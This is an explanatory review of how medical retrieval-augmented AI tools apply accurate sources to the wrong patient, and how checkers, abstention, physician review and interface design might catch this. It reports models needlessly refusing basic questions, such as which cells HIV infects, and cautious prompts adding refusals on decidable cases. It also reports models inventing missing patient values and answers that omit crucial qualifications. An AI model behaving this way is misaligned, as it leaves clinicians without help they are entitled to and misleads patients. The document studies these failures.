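| Errors found | 30 | 59 |
| Errors missed | 72 | 43 |
| False alarms | 102 | 75 |
| F1 | 0.256 | 0.500 |
| Messages with exactly the physician's codes | 33% | 50% |

Giving the reviewer past replies nearly doubled the number of errors found and reduced false alarms. But the better reviewer still missed 42% of the errors, and 56% of the codes it assigned were wrong. Blocking every flagged draft would therefore hold back many acceptable replies. Showing the flag to the clinician who will send the message is more useful, although false alarms take time to read.

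The codes cover problems such as incomplete advice, unclear wording and misread questions, so the results don't give a detection rate for context errors. The reviewer could even introduce a context error, because a past reply concerns a different patient, and advice that was right for that patient may make a correct draft look wrong. Comparing only drug names, as Caruzzo and colleagues' entity check does, is much easier.

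### M-Eval: weighing several articles

A checker that searches more of the literature might reject an answer based on a single unsuitable passage. *M-Eval* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach, borrowing from how reviewers of medical trials handle conflicting results. It takes five claims from an answer, one of which combines the full question with the chosen option. It then searches PubMed for more articles and gives each a reliability score *r*, based mainly on the type of study and adjusted for date and design flaws.

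A language model decides whether each article supports the claim (*y* = 1), contradicts it (*y* = −1) or does neither (*y* = 0). The score for a claim *c* is

*M*(*c*) = Σ *yᵢrᵢ*

If a systematic review with a reliability of 7 supports a claim and a trial with a reliability of 6 contradicts it, the total is +1 and the claim passes. The checker accepts an answer only if all five claims pass.

Sun and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy by up to 23.31%. For some models, however, it achieved its accuracy by rejecting nearly everything. In one test, about 24% of 2,000 answers were correct, and the checker used Qwen2.5-14B. Its accuracy was 72.1%, with a recall of 9.9% and a specificity of 90.9%. These figures fit together only if recall means the share of correct answers that the checker accepted. In numbers of answers, that gives roughly:

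- **Correct answers:** 480, of which it accepted 48 and rejected 432
- **Wrong answers:** 1,520, of which it accepted 138 and rejected 1,382

Only 48 of the 186 accepted answers (26%) were correct, compared with 24% of all answers, so acceptance was almost no indication that an answer was correct. A program that rejected every answer would have been right 76% of the time, more often than the checker. Increasing the number of articles from one to five made the checker less strict, raising recall from 9.9% to 16.0%, but accuracy fell by about two points.

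Llama-3-8B gave more balanced results, accepting 50.0% of correct answers and rejecting 65.7% of wrong ones, but the test included only about 150 answers. M-Eval also requires a search and a separate judgement on every article for each claim.

Additional evidence may not apply to the patient. If the model counts articles on septic shock as support for an answer about the bleeding man, the check repeats the context error. The reliability score can then make the error worse, because an excellent review of septic shock outweighs a weaker article on blood loss.

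### Doctor-RAG: repairing the step that failed

When a check does find a wrong answer, the system could start again or repair only the faulty part. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, trained a small model to read the record of a failed attempt, classify the error and find the earliest step that went wrong. The system keeps everything before that step and chooses a repair to suit the error:

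- **Format:** rewrite the final answer.
- **Reasoning:** keep the retrieved text and reason again from the faulty step.
- **Retriever:** reword a sound query and fetch more documents.
- **Search:** replace a query that rested on a mistaken assumption, with a new plan.

In one example, the question was which of two places in China lies further south. The system retrieved text placing one in the south of Liaoning province and the other in the northeast, but answered with the northeastern one. The repair kept the retrieved text and redid only the reasoning.

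With Qwen3-8B and a common method of alternating reasoning and search, Doctor-RAG corrected 21.8% of wrong answers, compared with 13.9% for the best competing method and 12.2% for starting again. Trying to repair all the failed answers on one question set took Doctor-RAG 308 seconds, while starting again took 713.

Locating the error correctly helps the system repair the answer. It repaired 22.1% of answers when the small model and a larger one classified the error the same way, and 10.5% when they didn't. The two models agreed in 81.3% of cases overall, but in 62.0% for search errors, the lowest rate of any type. That is discouraging for context errors, since a query based on a wrong diagnosis of septic shock would be a search error.

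The experiment used general knowledge questions, not medical ones, and the researchers applied the repair only to answers they already knew were wrong. A hospital system wouldn't know which answers were wrong, so it might also try to repair correct answers and might make some of them wrong. The experiment didn't measure how often this would happen.

### Declining when nothing fits

A model should say when no passage applies, but it need not always refuse to answer. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues gave excerpts from US, European and World Health Organization guidelines on HIV to two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's medical model MedGemma-27B. The prompt told the models to say if the excerpts were insufficient and then answer from their best medical judgement. GPT-4o graded the answers.

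Retrieval slightly lowered both models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and knowledge. The models often detected that the excerpts lacked the answer. They then sometimes answered from general knowledge, as instructed, and sometimes declined to answer. When asked which cells HIV mainly infects, one model replied only that the excerpts did not contain this information. That was probably true, but the question is basic, and a refusal doesn't help the doctor who asked it.

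The researchers then removed the questions for which the models had said that the guidelines lacked the information. This favours retrieval, because it leaves out cases where the search had failed. On the remaining questions, retrieval improved Llama's answers to the two more complex groups of questions but worsened its answers to simple ones. It helped MedGemma only on questions of middle difficulty. Some answers kept so closely to the excerpts that they failed to address the question.

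Whether a model should refuse to answer depends on whether the missing information could change the conclusion. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with clinical scores that add up points for risk factors. One score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and a total of two points means high risk.

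- **Enough information:** a patient has had a stroke, and the other items are unknown. The total is at least two, so the risk is high whatever the missing items are.
- **Too little information:** a patient is 80, diabetes is unknown, and the other risk factors are absent. The total could be one or two, so the model should answer "unable to determine".

In general, if *S*min and *S*max are the lowest and highest possible totals and *T* is the threshold, the model can decide when *S*min ≥ *T* or *S*max < *T*. Otherwise it should decline.

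Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models on scores that each model could explain correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct responses with a step-by-step reasoning prompt, and with the same prompt plus an instruction to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain.

| Model | Enough information | Too little information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81 → 85 | 57 → 57 |
| o3-pro | 97 → 97 | 38 → 47 |
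| GPT-4o | 79 → 86 | 60 → 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 → 100 | 50 → 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 → 93 | 60 → 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 → 62 | 73 → 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 → 89 | 36 → 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 → 72 | 73 → 69 |

The cautious instruction improved six models on cases with too little information, but it made four models worse on cases with enough information to decide. Gemini 3 Pro gained 17 points on the first kind of case and lost nothing on the second, so the results don't quite support Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion that reducing premature answers inevitably adds needless refusals. Each model was tested on only about 30 cases of each kind, though, so small differences mean little.

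With the step-by-step prompt, the models filled in missing items with plausible values in 102 of the 125 wrong responses. A model that matches passages to patients could make the same mistake by assuming an unrecorded infection. Asking the models afterwards whether their answers were correct didn't solve the problem.

A system could apply the same rule when it uses retrieved passages. If a doctor asks about sotrovimab without naming the covid-19 variant, the system should ask for it, because whether the early trials apply depends on the variant. The bleeding man's lactate level is also missing, but he has low blood pressure and reduced baroreceptor firing regardless, so the system has no reason to decline to answer.

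Needless refusals also add up when a developer combines several checks. If three independent checks each reject 10% of correct answers, only about 73% (0.9³) pass all three. A failed check should therefore usually lead to another search, a question to the doctor, or an answer clearly labelled as lacking a suitable source. The system should refuse only when the missing information would change the advice.

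## Can clinicians and patients notice the error from the citations?

If the automatic checks miss a context error, only the reader can still catch it, and citations are supposed to make that possible. Suppose a doctor treating the man who is vomiting blood reads that his vascular resistance is probably low, and opens the reference. The link works, the journal is respected, and the sentence about low resistance in hyperdynamic septic shock is accurate and appears word for word. To find the mistake, the doctor has to ask whether this man has septic shock, which requires information about him that isn't in the paper.

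A doctor at the bedside would probably notice the blood. But doctors often consult these tools because they are unsure, and one who doesn't know what is causing the shock would have trouble recognizing that the text is about the wrong cause. Most patients would find this even harder.

The usual advice on reading citations addresses problems other than context errors. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, an essay on AI reference tools, tells clinicians to be wary if the sources are all old, or if the tool gives an unhedged answer on a contested topic. These checks are good ways to catch a treatment that later trials have overturned. But a recent guideline on septic shock would pass both checks even if the tool applied it to the wrong patient.

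Checking citations is also often wasted effort, since more than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited in Kim and colleagues' study were irrelevant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI outputs that are harder to verify. Adding reasons to an output doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. A citation to a real article could plausibly do the same.

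### Physicians who received flawed advice

No published trial appears to have tested whether doctors notice context errors. The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave physicians other kinds of flawed advice.

One randomized trial tested automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

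According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Physicians with unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

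These averages include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points per altered case (2 × 14.0). The physicians had twelve and a half minutes per case, so haste is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

*Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, describes the planned errors as "deliberately flawed diagnostic information" and mentions no citations. The physicians therefore had to notice that a recommendation was wrong, which is a different task from noticing that an accurate source is about another kind of patient.

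Specialists coped better with poor advice in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers recruited 228 US critical care physicians, who each decided on fluids and vasopressors for four to six complex patients, with AI advice on all but one. The advice came from a model that finds similar past patients and estimates the risk of death under each treatment. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats: the treatment with the lowest estimated risk, two or three low-risk options to consider, or one to three high-risk options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice.

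| Advice | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the formats differed significantly from no advice, but a single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid. Physicians who received a recommendation chose far better plans than the ones recommended. They still moved towards the exact plan the model recommended about as much when it was poor as when it was good. But they often changed a poor plan by one step, for instance by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the vasopressors, and these adjusted plans were usually better than plans further from the recommendation. Several physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder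 about the patient.

That kind of adjustment suits a treatment that can be increased or decreased. It would help less with a context error about the cause of shock, because a slightly modified plan for septic shock still wouldn't control a patient's bleeding. All the patients in the study had probable sepsis, and the advice included no literature, so neither this study nor the trial in Pakistan directly tests context errors.

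AI advice can also improve decisions considerably, and doctors told to ignore it would lose that benefit. Bergamaschi and colleagues had nine primary care physicians plan care for 200 scenarios. Reviewing AI recommendations raised the share of plans that followed the reference guidance from 50.5% to 70.0%, mainly because the physicians left out less. That study didn't test citations either.

### Evaluations of literature tools in clinical use

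US physicians submit more than a million questions a day to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers from the medical literature. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence's answers to 620 of these questions with those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 1,156 blinded comparisons, 149 physicians judged pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty.

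OpenEvidence did best on all five dimensions. For accuracy, its win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Its largest margin was 38.8 points, for source quality. But the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations, so they couldn't have opened the sources. The results were similar among the smaller group who did see citations. The median time per comparison was 127 seconds, enough to read two answers but hardly enough to check their references.

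The physicians also barely agreed on which answers were easier to verify, with a weighted kappa of 0.09, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 for the other dimensions. None of the five dimensions separately measured whether the sources fitted the patient, so a sound guideline for the wrong condition could have earned a high mark for source quality. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and ran the survey. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, although its advantage persisted among those who didn't.

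Two smaller evaluations found answers that did not fit the clinical setting. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions and rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. Answers to searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than answers to searches from elsewhere, even though each search stated the clinician's institution and location. The clinicians were the study's own authors, and they made only 80 ratings.

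*OpenEvidence*, a review that considers the tool's use in Canada, notes that the tool often answers as if the user practises in the US unless the user specifies otherwise. A Canadian doctor could follow every link to a genuine US screening guideline and still apply the wrong starting age. When the reviewers repeated a question a month later, the longer form of answer contained ten new references, so a colleague who asks the same question may be checking different sources.

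### Accurate sentences that mislead patients

Patients often ask questions that contain an assumption, and a literal answer can leave it unchallenged. Wong, Ali and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, using 178 searches on Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, which summarise web pages with citations. They had GPT-4o check the answers for particular omissions and reviewed a sample of its labels.

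Thirty-nine of the searches concerned 13 diagnoses that the medical literature treats as controversial. Google and Perplexity always mentioned the dispute when the researchers entered only the name of the condition. When the researchers asked for its symptoms, which presupposes that the condition exists, Google mentioned the dispute in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%. The other answers listed symptoms but left out the warning in the original sources. A patient who checked a symptom against the cited page would find it there, and would learn of the dispute only by reading further.

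The other 139 searches concerned 28 medical procedures. The researchers asked why each one is safe and why it is dangerous, then compared the two sets of cited pages, *A* and *B*, by their Jaccard similarity:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The overlap value is 1 for identical sets of cited pages and 0 for sets with nothing in common. It averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer cited ten pages, the two answers would share about three on Google and five on Perplexity. So a worried patient and a confident one would each find that the citations supported their view.

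Searches for complications produced long lists, but only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's included any statistics on how rare the complications were. Only 6% of Google's answers and 10% of Perplexity's mentioned the procedure's benefits.

The clearest example of a sentence that misleads outside its context came from a search on whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer. The answer stated, with a citation, that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. It left out the source's qualification that the operation offers no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations. This is strictly a misreading by omission, but it has the same effect as a context error on a patient without such a mutation, who may expect a benefit that applies only to other patients.

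Another case comes closer to the strict definition. Some answers to searches about trans men appeared to use information on trans patients assigned male at birth. If that information was accurate, the error was applying it to the wrong population.

The percentages describe older products, since Perplexity then ran on a version of Llama 3.1. Wong and colleagues recommend that developers build systems that reason about what a patient is trying to find out and what a source as a whole is meant to convey. They also suggest learning from how clinicians talk with patients, and designing systems to account for how a patient might misunderstand or act on an answer.

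### What US guidance expects

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

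The FDA recommends that developers identify the sources and make them available, in terms the intended user can understand. A working citation goes a long way towards that. But the agency also recommends that the software provide relevant facts about the patient, point out missing information, and make clear how it applied its logic to that patient. Its examples are more specific:

- **Kidney failure:** software that lists treatment options describes how the patient's information matches the criteria in the guidelines.
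- **Cancer drugs:** software that ranks drugs by published results identifies the studies that most closely match the patient's diagnosis and demographics.
- **Depression:** similar software fails the condition because it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the closest matches.

Judging by these examples, a citation alone doesn't meet the aim. A doctor can use it to confirm what the source says, but also needs to know why the software selected that source as relevant to this patient.

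Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the condition because the FDA thinks the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. A tool intended to guide emergency treatment of the bleeding man would therefore probably count as a device, even if its citations were good. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, points out that the agency still hasn't said which decisions are time-critical.

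The exemption applies only to tools for professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients counts as a device, and the FDA handles it under other policies, so this condition doesn't set a standard for what a patient should be able to check. The agency is still deciding how to regulate generative AI. It published a discussion paper in August 2026, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that hundreds of comments followed.

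### Showing the source's patients beside the reader's own

An interface could put the match itself in front of the reader. For the passage on hyperdynamic septic shock, the display might look like this:

| | This patient's record | The cited source |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of shock | Vomiting blood; no infection recorded | Infection |
| Heart's output | Not measured | Normal or high |
| Relevant history | Heavy drinking, swollen abdomen | Not specified |

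A doctor could spot the problem in the first row within seconds, without opening the article. As with automatic matching, the software would have to fill the middle column from the record, not from the model's diagnosis. To fill the last column, it would need the source's title and headings as well as the passage.

No published trial appears to have tested a display like this against context errors, but a simpler signal has helped physicians with wrong recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different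 families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the traffic light would turn green for the bleeding man if the three models also misclassified him as septic.

More detail doesn't always help. In the sepsis study, physicians who received several options did no better than those who received no advice, and some found the conflicting options frustrating. The FDA also warns against information overload. It would make sense to show the comparison only for the source the recommendation depends on, and to keep the others a click away.

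Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. A tool could therefore ask the clinician for a working diagnosis first, then compare the cited source with it. The tool should probably withhold that diagnosis from the model that writes the answer, because in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, models were more likely to miss the right diagnosis when given a clinician's mistaken list.

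Patients may not know their diagnosis or be able to interpret a table, so a plain question would suit them better. In the mastectomy example, the answer could include a statement that the preventive benefit applies to women with certain gene mutations, followed by the question "Have you had a genetic test?"
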